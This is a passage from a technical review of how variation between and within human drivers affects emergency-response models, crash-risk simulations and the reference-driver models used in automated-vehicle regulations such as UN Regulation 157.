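The variance between the three drivers' averages is 0.107 and the average variance within drivers is 0.163, so lasting differences between drivers make up 40 per cent of the total variance of 0.27. Knowing every driver's average exactly would cut the standard deviation of the prediction errors only from 0.52 to 0.40 seconds. The averages also don't show that driver C is less consistent than the others, which accounts for the slowest response.

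Separating differences between drivers from variation within each driver requires several responses from each person, and the few studies that have them give different answers for different parts of the response. In Irwin and colleagues' stop-sign experiment, drivers who were waiting for the sign each drove three times, twice on one day and again a week later. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that lies between people, was 0.74. But that figure is for the average of three drives, and averaging hides much of the variation within each person. By the standard conversion, the share for one drive is about 49 per cent. For one response, it would be somewhere between 16 and 49 per cent, depending on how much people vary within a drive.

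Benderius and colleagues come closest to an answer for real emergencies because they tested each driver in one surprise emergency and several repeats. Drivers who turned the wheel far and fast when surprised did the same in the repeats, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.97. The time to collision at which they began to steer showed no such correlation. This suggests that each driver has a consistent way of steering but doesn't consistently start at the same time to collision.

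The evidence is limited, however. Only eight of the 24 drivers had usable successful escapes in both conditions, so the true value of the lowest of those correlations could be about 0.65. Half the drivers also had trucks with electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. If each driver kept the same truck throughout, as seems likely, some of the consistency may come from the truck rather than the driver.

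Glance length may depend more on the individual driver than response time does. In the Gemini Live study, the type of task explained about 6 per cent of the variance in average glance length. Adding the statistical model's effects for individuals, presumably the participants, raised this to 50 per cent. If drivers who take long glances one day also do so on other days, eye tracking could help estimate a driver's risk before an emergency occurs.

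### Models with personal settings

Several teams have tried to build such differences into driver models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding driver cognition and decision-making behaviors in high-risk scenarios*, used a drift-diffusion model, a form of evidence accumulation with two boundaries. Here, reaching one boundary means steering and reaching the other means braking. They gave each driver a risk sensitivity, R, which changes three settings:

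new drift = drift + λ × R

new boundary = boundary × e^(−η × R)

new starting point = starting point + ρ × R

The drift is the average rate at which evidence builds up, and λ, η and ρ set how strongly R affects each part. A more sensitive driver gathers evidence faster, needs less of it and starts biased towards steering.

The team fitted the model to 58 people who faced three simulated conflicts: a car cutting in, a vehicle ahead braking hard, and a car ahead changing lanes to reveal a stationary obstacle. They sorted the drivers into high, medium and low sensitivity groups by how hard each braked or swerved in the same conflicts. The finding that sensitive drivers respond more decisively is therefore partly circular, because responding decisively put them in the sensitive group.

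The figures in Huang and colleagues' paper do not show that their drift-diffusion model predicts drivers' choices better than older models, although they report that it outperforms them. In the cut-in conflict, it matched drivers' choice between braking and steering in 85 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on speed. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following model that can only brake, matched 88 to 100 per cent and did better at all four speeds. Matching most drivers was easy for a model that only brakes, because 54 of the 58 drivers braked. Huang and colleagues also count it in their model's favour that it never crashed, but two of the real drivers did, so a model of human drivers should sometimes crash too.

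More importantly, the comparison did not test the personal settings, because it used the same values for every driver within each type of conflict. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Human Decision-Making in High-Risk Driving Scenarios*, had already fitted an earlier version of the model to the rear-end conflict, but their drivers appear to come from the same simulator study, so it adds little independent support.

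Other attempts have had related problems. Svärd built models that learn a driver's steering and speed control during the drive. The models could tell driving styles apart, but she judged their predictions unsatisfactory. Floreano and Niro trained a neural network to predict when and how hard a driver would brake at their T-junction. Its inputs included the driver's profile and the moment the driver noticed the turning car, which nobody knows until the emergency has begun.

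A fair test would estimate each driver's settings from some emergencies, then check whether they predict the same person's response to a different one better than a model that treats everyone alike. Huang and colleagues have the data to fit the settings to two of their conflicts and predict the third, but they report no such test. Until someone runs one, personal settings describe how drivers behaved in past emergencies, with little evidence that they predict behaviour in the next one.

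## Crash risk computed from an average driver and from a distribution of drivers

A simulation can produce the right number of crashes without identifying which drivers are slow, as long as it includes the right number of slow drivers. A model of one average driver includes no slow drivers. This matters because a crash is a threshold event, in which a few centimetres of stopping distance can decide whether a driver collides or avoids the collision completely.

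For a car approaching a stationary obstacle:

stopping distance = v × T + v² ÷ (2 × a)

Here v is the speed, T the response time and a the average deceleration during braking. A driver who only brakes will crash if the stopping distance is longer than D, the distance to the obstacle. Let h(T, a) be 1 if the driver crashes and 0 otherwise. Then, in general:

share of drivers who crash = average of h(T, a) ≠ h(average T, average a)

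The share of drivers who crash can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, but a model of the average driver can only give 0 or 100.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when an obstacle appears 60 metres ahead. Response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.2 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale. This gives a mean of 1.30 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.54 seconds, about the widest spread that D'Addario measured for surprise hazards. Everyone brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The average driver, who responds in 1.30 seconds, travels 26 metres before braking and 33.3 metres while braking, and stops 0.7 metres short of the obstacle.

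A model of the average driver predicts no crashes. But the 40 per cent of drivers who take longer than 1.33 seconds to respond will hit the obstacle. If half of all drivers brake at 5 metres per second squared and half at 7, the average braking rate is still 6, but 46 per cent crash. The share rises because braking at 5 instead of 6 adds 6.7 metres to the stopping distance, while braking at 7 saves only 4.8.

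If the obstacle is 50 metres away, the model based on the average driver predicts that everybody will hit it. But 20 per cent of the mixed group, in which both response time and braking vary, stop in time.

| Distance to obstacle | Average driver | Share of mixed group who crash |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Crashes at 38 km/h | 80% |
| 60 m | Stops | 46% |
| 80 m | Stops | 6.5% |
| 100 m | Stops | 0.7% |

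If conflicts were spread evenly over all distances from 0 to 120 metres, these errors would nearly cancel. The average driver would crash in 49 per cent of conflicts and the mixed group in 50 per cent. On real roads, though, mild conflicts are much more common than severe ones. With 10 conflicts at 50 metres, 100 at 60, 1,000 at 80 and 10,000 at 100, the average driver would crash 10 times and the mixed group about 190 times. About 71 of those 190 crashes would happen at 100 metres, where the average driver stops with 40 metres to spare.

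The example uses the same response times at every distance, although real drivers respond sooner when the danger is more urgent. The figures therefore show how the averaging error works but are not estimates of real crash rates.

### Impact speed, non-response and correlation

For a driver who has started braking but cannot stop in time:

impact speed = √(v² − 2 × a × (D − v × T))

A car loses much of its speed in the last few metres of braking, so a small delay can greatly increase the impact speed. If a car travelling at 72 km/h brakes at 6 metres per second squared, a driver who responds 0.1 seconds too late to stop hits the obstacle at 18 km/h, and one who responds 0.5 seconds too late hits it at 39 km/h. When the obstacle is 60 metres away, 20 per cent of the mixed group hit it at more than 36 km/h, and 1.1 per cent hit it at 72 km/h because they have not yet begun to brake.

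If one driver in a hundred never responds, the share who crash at 60 metres rises only from 46 to 47 per cent, but the share who crash at full speed nearly doubles, from 1.1 to 2.1 per cent. At 100 metres, the share who crash more than doubles, from 0.7 to 1.7 per cent. A small group of non-responders therefore causes the largest proportional increases in crashes in the mildest conflicts and in the most severe impacts.

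The calculation so far also assumes that drivers who react slowly brake as hard as those who react quickly. If the slower half of the group brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the quicker half at 7, the same drivers both react late and brake weakly. If the slower half brakes harder, they partly make up for the delay.

| Distance to obstacle | Slower half brakes harder | No relationship | Slower half brakes more gently |
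|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 43% crash | 46% | 50% |
| 80 m | 2.8% crash | 6.5% | 10.1% |

The relationship between response time and braking makes little difference to the number of crashes at 60 metres, but at 80 metres it changes the number by a factor of more than three. In the recordings that Markkula and colleagues analysed, braking built up faster when the danger was more advanced, which suggests that late responders partly make up for the delay. A very tired driver, however, could both respond late and brake gently. A simulation that draws response time and braking independently leaves out both effects.

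### Why the middle of a distribution says little about its tail

Using a distribution instead of an average only helps if the tail of the distribution is accurate. Researchers usually choose a curve that fits their data well, but nearly all of those data come from the middle of the distribution, so a curve can fit well and still have the wrong tail.

In the worked example, a similar-looking log-logistic curve could replace the lognormal one, with the same median and the same middle half of drivers responding between 0.92 and 1.57 seconds. The slowest tenth of drivers would then take at least 2.06 seconds to respond, compared with 2.00 on the lognormal curve. A hundred participants would be too few to tell the curves apart. But with the obstacle 100 metres away, 1.8 per cent of drivers crash on the log-logistic curve, compared with 0.7 per cent on the lognormal. At 120 metres, the log-logistic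 curve gives nearly seven times as many crashes.

More data would help, but the amount needed is enormous. The SHRP2 study recorded 3,958 years of driving and captured only 125 rear-end crashes.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, measured how much the choice of curve for prediction errors matters in ordinary driving. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead and the uncertainty of that prediction. They divided each error by the network's predicted standard deviation to pool errors from different situations. If the errors followed a normal distribution, only about one in 1.7 million would exceed five standard deviations. Across recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China, errors that large were on average about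 71,000 times as common as that.

Chen and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with a curve whose tail shrinks much more slowly:

share of errors larger than x = (1 + x ÷ c)^(1 ÷ k)

Here c sets the scale and k, which is always negative, sets how heavy the tail is. The researchers put both curves into a traffic simulation based on German motorway recordings. With the normal distribution, the simulated vehicles drove 35.3 million miles without a crash. Real drivers would have had about 70 crashes over that distance. With the new curve, the simulated vehicles crashed 3.1 times per million miles, against about 2 for real drivers.

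This is strong evidence against the normal distribution but weaker evidence for the new curve. Judging by the published test statistics, the simulation with the new curve produced only about four crashes in 1.3 million miles, so the underlying rate could be from just under 1 to about 8 crashes per million miles.

The large errors are also too frequent to be emergencies. At one of the German sites, the fitted values (c = 2.21 and k = −0.223) put one prediction in 200 beyond five standard deviations. With a prediction every 0.2 seconds, that is one every 40 seconds. Most of these errors probably come from everyday actions that the network failed to predict, such as a driver lifting off the accelerator. The simulation also draws a new random error at every step, whereas a driver looking at a phone may do nothing for several seconds. It could therefore produce a realistic number of crashes from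 unrealistic causes, which would make it a poor guide to which safety system would prevent them.

### Replaying the same crashes with different drivers

Bärgman, Boda and Dozza (2017), in *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes*, tested how much the choice of driver model changes the estimated benefit of a safety system. They ran counterfactual simulations of 34 rear-end crashes from the SHRP2 recordings, using several driver models, with and without each of two systems. The systems were forward collision warning, which alerts the driver, and automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes itself.

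The share of crashes that the warning prevented varied widely between driver models built on different ideas, but little between models built on similar ones. For emergency braking, the choice of model made little difference. Bärgman and colleagues had expected this, because a warning works only if the driver responds, while emergency braking doesn't need the driver to act. The sample is so small that each crash changes the share by about three percentage points, but the contrast between the two systems has a clear physical cause.

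In the worked example, the average driver and the mixed group can give different estimates of a warning's benefit. A warning that makes everyone respond 0.2 seconds sooner saves four metres at 72 km/h. With the obstacle 60 metres away, the average driver stops in time with or without the warning, so its estimated benefit is zero. At 56 metres, the average driver stops in time only with the warning, so it appears to prevent every crash. In the mixed group, the warning cuts the share who crash from 46 to 33 per cent at 60 metres and from 61 to 46 per cent at 56 metres, preventing about a quarter of the crashes in both cases.

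According to *Driver interaction with vulnerable road users* (Boda, 2019), the driver models in such replays usually had just one fixed reaction time to a warning. Most of the others drew a response from a statistical distribution that ignored how urgent the situation was. Drawing from a distribution removes the all-or-nothing results but not the error from ignoring urgency.

An assistance system can also change the distribution of drivers' behaviour. Bärgman and Victor replayed SHRP2 rear-end crashes with both the system's direct effect and its effect on how drivers looked away from the road. A replay that keeps drivers' original glances may overestimate the benefit if drivers look away more once they have the system.

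### Making crashes out of near-crashes

Some countries lack detailed crash records, so developers have considered generating artificial crashes from recordings of ordinary driving. Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, compared these artificial crashes with 134 reconstructed rear-end crashes on German motorways.

The simulations used near-crashes from SHRP2 and braking events from highD, a set of drone recordings of 110,000 vehicles on German motorways. The highD events were moments when a vehicle braked with another fairly close behind. In each simulation, the vehicle ahead braked as it had in the recording, and the following vehicle kept a constant speed until it hit, as if its driver were asleep. This produced 378 crashes from the German recordings and 131 from the American near-crashes.

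Even with sleeping drivers, the simulated crashes were much milder than the real ones, because most of the simulated situations began with the vehicles travelling at similar speeds. The initial speed difference was within 10 km/h in 75 per cent of the American cases and 89 per cent of the German drone cases, but in only 13 per cent of the real crashes. In many real crashes, a vehicle had come up fast behind one that was stationary or much slower, and recordings of vehicles following each other at similar speeds contain few such events. Even the worst possible driver cannot produce a high-speed impact from a low-speed conflict, so a simulation needs a realistic distribution of situations as well as of drivers.

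Olleja and colleagues then added two designs of emergency braking to every crash. The basic design brakes at about the last moment when braking can still prevent the crash. To avoid unnecessary braking, the other waits until the driver could no longer comfortably steer around the vehicle ahead.

| Source of crashes | Number | Crashes left with the basic design | Crashes left with the design that waits |
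|---|---|---|---|
| Real German crashes | 134 | 22 (16%) | 34 (25%) |
| US near-crashes | 131 | 12 (9%) | 20 (15%) |
| Everyday German driving | 378 | 11 (3%) | 41 (11%) |

The basic design would leave 3 per cent of crashes unprevented when judged by everyday driving, and 16 per cent when judged by real crashes. The result from near-crashes was closer to the result from real crashes, and the time from the start of braking to the impact was similar. Olleja and colleagues conclude that near-crashes may be useful for comparing systems, though they still prefer real crash data.

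The comparison is somewhat unfair to the artificial crashes. The German database includes only crashes in which investigators suspected an injury, so it leaves out the mildest. The American near-crashes also came from all kinds of road, many of them slower than a motorway.

### Checking simulated crashes against real ones

Olleja's doctoral thesis, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (2026), cites a 2025 review of simulations that use models of human behaviour to generate scenarios. The review found almost no studies that had tested whether the resulting crashes had realistic impact speeds or injury risks.

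More realistic simulated drivers do not automatically make the severity of crashes more realistic. Olleja describes a 2024 study that gave its simulated drivers a mixture of glances away from the road, sleepiness and weak braking. The average change in speed during impact was only about half that for drivers who never responded. Olleja's own artificial crashes were already too mild with sleeping drivers, so more realistic drivers would have made them even milder.

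One remedy is to combine databases of investigated crashes, which contain too many severe crashes, with recordings of everyday driving, which contain too few. *Model-based generation of representative rear-end crash scenarios across the full severity range* (Wu, Flannagan and Bärgman, 2024) used both to generate crashes ranging from damaged bumpers to deaths.

One analysis in Olleja's thesis uses 174 of these generated crashes to calculate risk from a full distribution of driver behaviour, in five steps.

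1. Take a crash and remove whatever the following driver did to avoid it.
2. Sort drivers' glances away from the road by length, using recordings of real driving at a particular time gap.
3. Replay the crash once for each glance length, followed by a reaction time and braking, and record whether the vehicles collide.
4. Weight each result by how common that glance length is, and add them up.
5. Repeat for every crash and every time gap.

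The recordings came from more than 6,000 hours of driving. Drivers looked away for slightly less time when they were closer to the vehicle ahead. At a time gap of 0.7 seconds, the estimated risk was about 25 per cent lower than if they had glanced as they did at a 3.1-second gap, but it was still much higher than at longer gaps. A model that used only the average glance could easily have missed this adaptation, because it came mainly from the longest glances.

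The result is least certain at very short time gaps, where it matters most, because such gaps were rare even in this large dataset. The recordings also did not identify who was driving, so a few people may account for most of the long glances.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* compares CrashSim's crashes with real ones by crash type, point of impact, reaction time and braking severity, and finds that they match better than crashes from rival programs. These comparisons test whether the mix of simulated crashes is realistic, but they cannot test whether crashes happen as often as in real traffic, and a safety case for an automated vehicle needs both tests.

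Matching the amount of traffic is even weaker evidence. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) compares two models of drivers at intersections, the rule-based Wiedemann model and a machine-learning model. Both reproduced the number of vehicles within the usual tolerance, so both would have passed a check of traffic counts alone. But vehicles under the Wiedemann model followed almost identical paths, while those under the machine-learning model varied in a way that looked more like real traffic.

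### When an average driver is good enough

An average driver is often adequate for deciding which of two similar designs is better. In *Quantitative Driver Behavior Modelling for Active Safety Assessment Expansion (QUADRAE)*, Bärgman, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues distinguish absolute results, such as the number of crashes a system prevents, from relative results, such as whether one system is more effective than another. A crude model can get the relative result right because the same error affects both systems. In all three sets of data in the emergency braking study, the basic design left fewer crashes than the design that waits, although the sleeping driver was plainly unrealistic and the percentages differed several-fold.

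This argument works when the two designs act in much the same way, but it can fail when they help different drivers. In the worked example, the warning that makes everyone respond 0.2 seconds sooner could be compared with a system that brakes only if the driver has done nothing after 1.9 seconds, and then as hard as that driver would have. The average driver responds after 1.3 seconds and never triggers the braking system, so a model of that driver would rank the warning higher. That ranking is correct when the obstacle is 60 metres away. The warning cuts the share of drivers who crash from 46 to 33 per cent, while the braking system acts too late to prevent any crashes. At 80 metres the braking system is better, cutting the share from 6.5 per cent to zero, while the warning cuts it to 4.2 per cent.

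The average driver is also a good guide when a conflict is far from the threshold. If the obstacle is 25 metres away, nobody in the example can stop, because even the hardest brakers need 28.6 metres once they begin to brake. At 120 metres, the average driver can stop, and so can about 99.9 per cent of drivers. Whether the rest matter depends on how many such conflicts there are. In a million of them, the lognormal curve gives about 860 crashes and the average driver gives none.

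## Reference drivers in vehicle approval rules

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 automated lane keeping on motorways, uses models of a single driver to set the standard a system must meet. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes it as the first regulation for a system that takes over the whole driving task for part of a trip. The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

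Annex 3 of the regulation, published by the UN's vehicle-rules body UNECE, explains how to tell which collisions are preventable in cut-ins, cut-outs and deceleration conflicts. In a cut-out, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle. In a deceleration conflict, the car ahead brakes suddenly.

The automated vehicle must avoid any collision that a model of a "competent and careful" driver avoids in simulation. If the modelled driver crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable. According to the annex, an automated system may be able to avoid some of these collisions too, but it does not have to do so to pass. The annex includes two driver models as guidance without ranking them, and they drive very differently.

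### A driver with fixed delays

Performance model 1 uses the same delays in every conflict. The Japanese car makers' association JAMA has published some background to the model, but the regulation gives no sources for the delay values, as Olleja and colleagues point out. In a cut-in, the model works as follows.

1. The car in the next lane may wander up to 0.375 metres either side of the centre of its lane. The model ignores movement within this zone.
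2. When the centre of the car leaves the zone, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking can start.
4. The driver brakes only if the TTC is below two seconds. If it is longer, the driver waits until it has fallen that far.
5. Deceleration builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 metres per second squared, and stays there.

The annex allows braking of up to 0.85 g once the two cars fully overlap. It describes the values as those of an attentive driver in a car with assistance systems, which may be why the braking is harder than most drivers manage without that assistance.

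If a car starts to cut in while the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres during the model's 1.15-second delay and by another 9.5 metres while the model slows to the car's speed. A collision is therefore preventable if the gap was at least 21 metres when the car left its wandering zone. An automated vehicle that hits the car fails only if the gap was at least that large.

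In a cut-out, the same delays apply, but the trigger is a time gap of less than two seconds. In a deceleration conflict, the 0.4 seconds begin when the car ahead brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared. Taken literally, the model never responds to a car that brakes at 4, even if that car brakes until it stops. This may matter little in the annex, which deals with sudden hard braking, but it makes the model unsuitable as a general description of a driver.

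### A driver who brakes in proportion to the risk

Performance model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model, comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which has published its code. The model uses fuzzy logic, which replaces yes-or-no thresholds with degrees between 0 and 1, so the simulated driver can brake a little for a small risk and hard for a large one.

In a cut-in, the model first checks whether the two paths will meet. The other car has to be ahead, slower and moving sideways towards the driver. It also has to be due to reach the driver's path before the driver has gone past:

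sideways distance ÷ sideways speed < (distance ahead + both cars' lengths) ÷ closing speed + 0.1 s

If all this holds, the model checks the distance ahead in two ways. The proactive check supposes that the other car might brake as hard as it can, which the annex puts at 7 metres per second squared. With v for the driver's speed and u for the other car's:

safe distance = 0.75 × v + v² ÷ (2 × 4) − u² ÷ (2 × 7) + 2

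unsafe distance = 0.75 × v + v² ÷ (2 × 6) − u² ÷ (2 × 7)

Here 0.75 seconds is the driver's reaction time, 4 metres per second squared is comfortable braking, and 6 metres per second squared is the hardest the simulated driver will brake. The model subtracts two metres from the actual distance and scores the result by where it lies between the safe distance (0) and the unsafe distance (1). The driver then brakes at 4 metres per second squared multiplied by that score.

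The critical check supposes that the other car keeps its speed. For a driver who has not yet begun to slow down:

critical safe distance = 0.75 × (v − u) + (v − u)² ÷ (2 × 4)

critical unsafe distance = 0.75 × (v − u) + (v − u)² ÷ (2 × 6)

If the score on this check is above 0, the model adds as much as 2 metres per second squared to the comfortable deceleration of 4. Braking begins after the reaction time and builds up at the same rate as in the fixed-delay model.

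In an invented example, a car cuts in at 20 metres per second ahead of a driver travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The table gives each model's braking at different distances, after its delays have passed and with the driver still travelling at 30 metres per second.

| Distance ahead | TTC | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 12 s | None | None |
| 90 m | 9 s | None | 2.1 m/s² |
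| 40 m | 4 s | None | 4.0 m/s² |
| 18 m | 1.8 s | 7.6 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| 15 m | 1.5 s | 7.6 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |

The fuzzy model can start braking seven seconds before the fixed-delay model, and very little sideways movement can trigger it. If both cars are 4.5 metres long and 1.7 metres apart sideways, the paths count as meeting at a distance of 90 metres even if the other car is drifting at only 0.2 metres per second, which a car wandering within its lane can easily do.

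Neither model can steer, although at motorway speeds a driver can often steer round a stationary vehicle when it is too late to stop. If a cut-out reveals a stationary vehicle that late, the collision counts as unpreventable, even if the next lane was empty.

Neither model accounts for differences between drivers either, so each brakes the same way every time it is given the same conflict. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes instead simulating how likely a skilled and attentive driver is to fail. "Preventable" then becomes a probability, and the regulator has to choose how high it must be. In a yes-or-no model, that choice is implicit in the reaction time. Suppose that attentive drivers' total delay follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.15 seconds and a spread of 0.3 on the log scale. In the earlier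 cut-in, with a closing speed of 10 metres per second, half of them would avoid a collision from 21 metres and 78 per cent from 24 metres.

### The models in real near-crashes

Before Olleja and colleagues tested the two models, researchers had tested them only on ordinary motorway driving, in a study by the developers of the Fuzzy Safety Model. In that study, the Fuzzy Safety Model often braked for vehicles that never crossed the lane marking.

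Olleja and colleagues ran counterfactual simulations of 38 cut-in near-crashes from the SHRP2 recordings. They assumed the human response started when the car's deceleration reached 0.2 metres per second squared, and kept the car at a constant speed from then until the model braked.

| | Human drivers | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
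| Median start of braking, compared with the human driver | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still wholly in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The fixed-delay model did not brake in four events, mostly because the TTC was still above two seconds when its delays ended. None of the four led to a collision. If nobody had braked, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision. The model failed in three of those 24, or 13 per cent, though with so few events the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 32 per cent.

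In all three collisions the other car was moving sideways fast, which matters because the model's delays are fixed. When a car 1.8 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide leaves its wandering zone, its side is 0.475 metres from the lane marking. If it moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second, it is only 0.1 metres over the marking when the model is ready to brake. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over and already in front of the driver. Real drivers respond sooner when danger develops faster, but the model cannot.

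The Fuzzy Safety Model has the opposite fault. It braked more than two seconds before the human driver in five events, and in one it responded to a car that was still two lanes away. It predicts that paths will meet but does not account for how soon. Olleja and colleagues suggest adding a measure of urgency to both models, such as the other car's sideways speed or the time it would take to reach the driver's path. They also recommend considering Waymo's reference model, which times its response by how surprising the other car's behaviour is.

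The half-second delay may be slightly exaggerated. A car can decelerate at 0.2 metres per second squared when the driver lifts off the accelerator, so some human "braking" probably began before the driver pressed the brake. The fixed-delay model does not include this initial slowing. The possible exaggeration does not affect the three collisions.

The sample leaves out drivers who steered, which favours models that can only brake, because braking alone would probably not have worked in some of those conflicts. Even so, the fixed-delay model crashed three times. The sample also leaves out distracted drivers, which puts the models at a disadvantage because they have to match a quicker group of humans. This second exclusion changed little, since distraction had contributed to only 6.3 per cent of the original 685 events.

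Near-crash data also leave out drivers who crashed, so a model replayed on near-crashes can only match the drivers' collision record or do worse. This probably matters little here, because only three of the 685 events were crashes. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the sample is closer to the average driver, or a little worse, than to a competent and careful one. A model of a competent and careful driver should therefore have braked at least as soon as they did.

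An automated vehicle that matched the fixed-delay model would therefore pass despite crashing in conflicts that ordinary volunteers escaped. Under the Fuzzy Safety Model, a vehicle could fail for a collision that no person would have avoided, because the model had begun braking for a drift that a competent driver would ignore. A car that copied this behaviour would brake for no visible reason, which would annoy passengers and be risky with traffic close behind. The models fail because their timing does not depend properly on the situation, and making them vary from driver to driver would not fix that.

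### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted two much broader sets of rules for automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a separate agreement that includes the United States. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in its agreement object within six months.

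Regulation 185 and the draft global regulation both compare the automated vehicle with a human driver. Regulation 185 requires, as a "general concept", that the system deliver safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in the British Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The draft global regulation had nearly the same wording. It also had a flat requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", according to the US industry group Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026).

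Most of the requirements concern the manufacturer. UN News (2026) lists an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, checks on the credibility of simulations and other test environments, continuous monitoring after sale, and a data recorder in every vehicle. The manufacturer must also present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said at a meeting in March 2026 that the rules rely on these elements more than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley also notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft set no single performance threshold.

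The manufacturer therefore has to explain what a competent and careful driver would do. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation of the clause. Under the proposal, manufacturers could use a reference driver model, a list of good driving behaviours or both, and authorities would not presume that any approach is better. Manufacturers would also have to account for national differences and select any data on human drivers appropriately.

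This avoids writing a faulty model into law, which is an advantage given the results for Regulation 157. But two manufacturers can meet different standards and both pass. An authority that receives a safety case has to judge whether the chosen driver is good enough, and the manufacturer has an interest in choosing one that reacts slowly. The drafting group is still working, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a second phase planned for 2026 to 2028.

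### How different countries define the human

The legal definitions of "unreasonable risk" compare automated vehicles with different human drivers. Regulation 157 defines it as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle. The EU's own rule for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as adopted in 2022, compares the risk with "a manually driven vehicle" in comparable transport services and situations, without specifying that it is driven competently and carefully. Read literally, that includes vehicles with tired or drunk drivers, which is a lower standard.

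These definitions do not specify how to measure the risk. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that a comparison with a careful human could be based on accident statistics, how often vehicles break traffic rules, or changes in traffic flow.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for better road safety overall. In June 2026 the Department for Transport proposed setting the standard at "equivalent". It wants to test this through behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Its ten draft principles contain no reference driver model. The closest they come to defining such a driver is in the tenth, under which any human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are unimpaired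 and undistracted and who obey traffic rules. Other parts of the framework, not the principles, will cover the moment when a person takes back control.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete definition of a competent and careful driver as a person skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. An examiner can judge whether someone meets this standard, but it is well above the level of the ordinary licence holder and includes no figure for how quickly such a person brakes in an emergency.

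According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's delegate told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the draft global one, with additional and more detailed provisions. The Chinese regulation therefore presumably starts from the draft's competent and careful driver.

A reference driver is harder to use in US rules, because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles and the law requires federal safety standards to be objective and measurable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that a comparison with a competent and careful driver does not meet that requirement, because nobody has specified the baseline or how to show that a vehicle matches it. It wants measurable tests based on scenarios instead. The group represents car makers and developers, who would have to meet the standard, but its objection about measurement is sound.

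NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the global agreement are expected to start the process of bringing all or part of an adopted regulation into national law. A country that decides it cannot must give its reasons in writing. A vote for the global regulation in Geneva would therefore not by itself create a human-driver standard in US law.

### Which driver should set the pass mark

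The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted on three possible safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. The Department for Transport reports that everybody agreed automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but that opinions differed beyond that. The contents list of the report published by the Scottish Law Commission includes a heading for the view that all three standards were too low.

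"Average" can describe drivers' crash rate or their reactions. The average crash rate includes the crashes of people who are drunk, asleep or texting, so a driver who always reacts at the average level is far safer than that rate suggests. In the earlier invented example, that driver crashed far less often than a realistic mixture of drivers. A vehicle that always matched an average reaction would therefore be a great improvement.

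The argument for using an attentive driver as the reference is that people already expect each other to drive attentively. It also excludes drunk and distracted drivers, which is hard to object to. The public seems to accept this standard once it is explained. In six workshops for the Department for Transport, people were more positive about a "careful and competent" standard when it was clear that this meant better than the average driver.

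Attentive drivers still differ from each other. The next table uses the earlier cut-in, with the gap closing at 10 metres per second, the same distribution of delays and the same braking for every driver.

| Driver who sets the pass mark | Delay before braking | Shortest gap at which a collision is preventable |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than 90% of attentive drivers | 1.69 s | 26 m |
| Median attentive driver | 1.15 s | 21 m |
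| Faster than 90% | 0.78 s | 17 m |
| Faster than 99% | 0.57 s | 15 m |
| No delay at all | 0 s | 9.5 m |

In this conflict, the choice between a human and a machine matters more than the choice between good human drivers. Replacing the median driver with one in the fastest tenth shortens the gap by less than four metres, while removing the human delay altogether shortens it by more than eleven.

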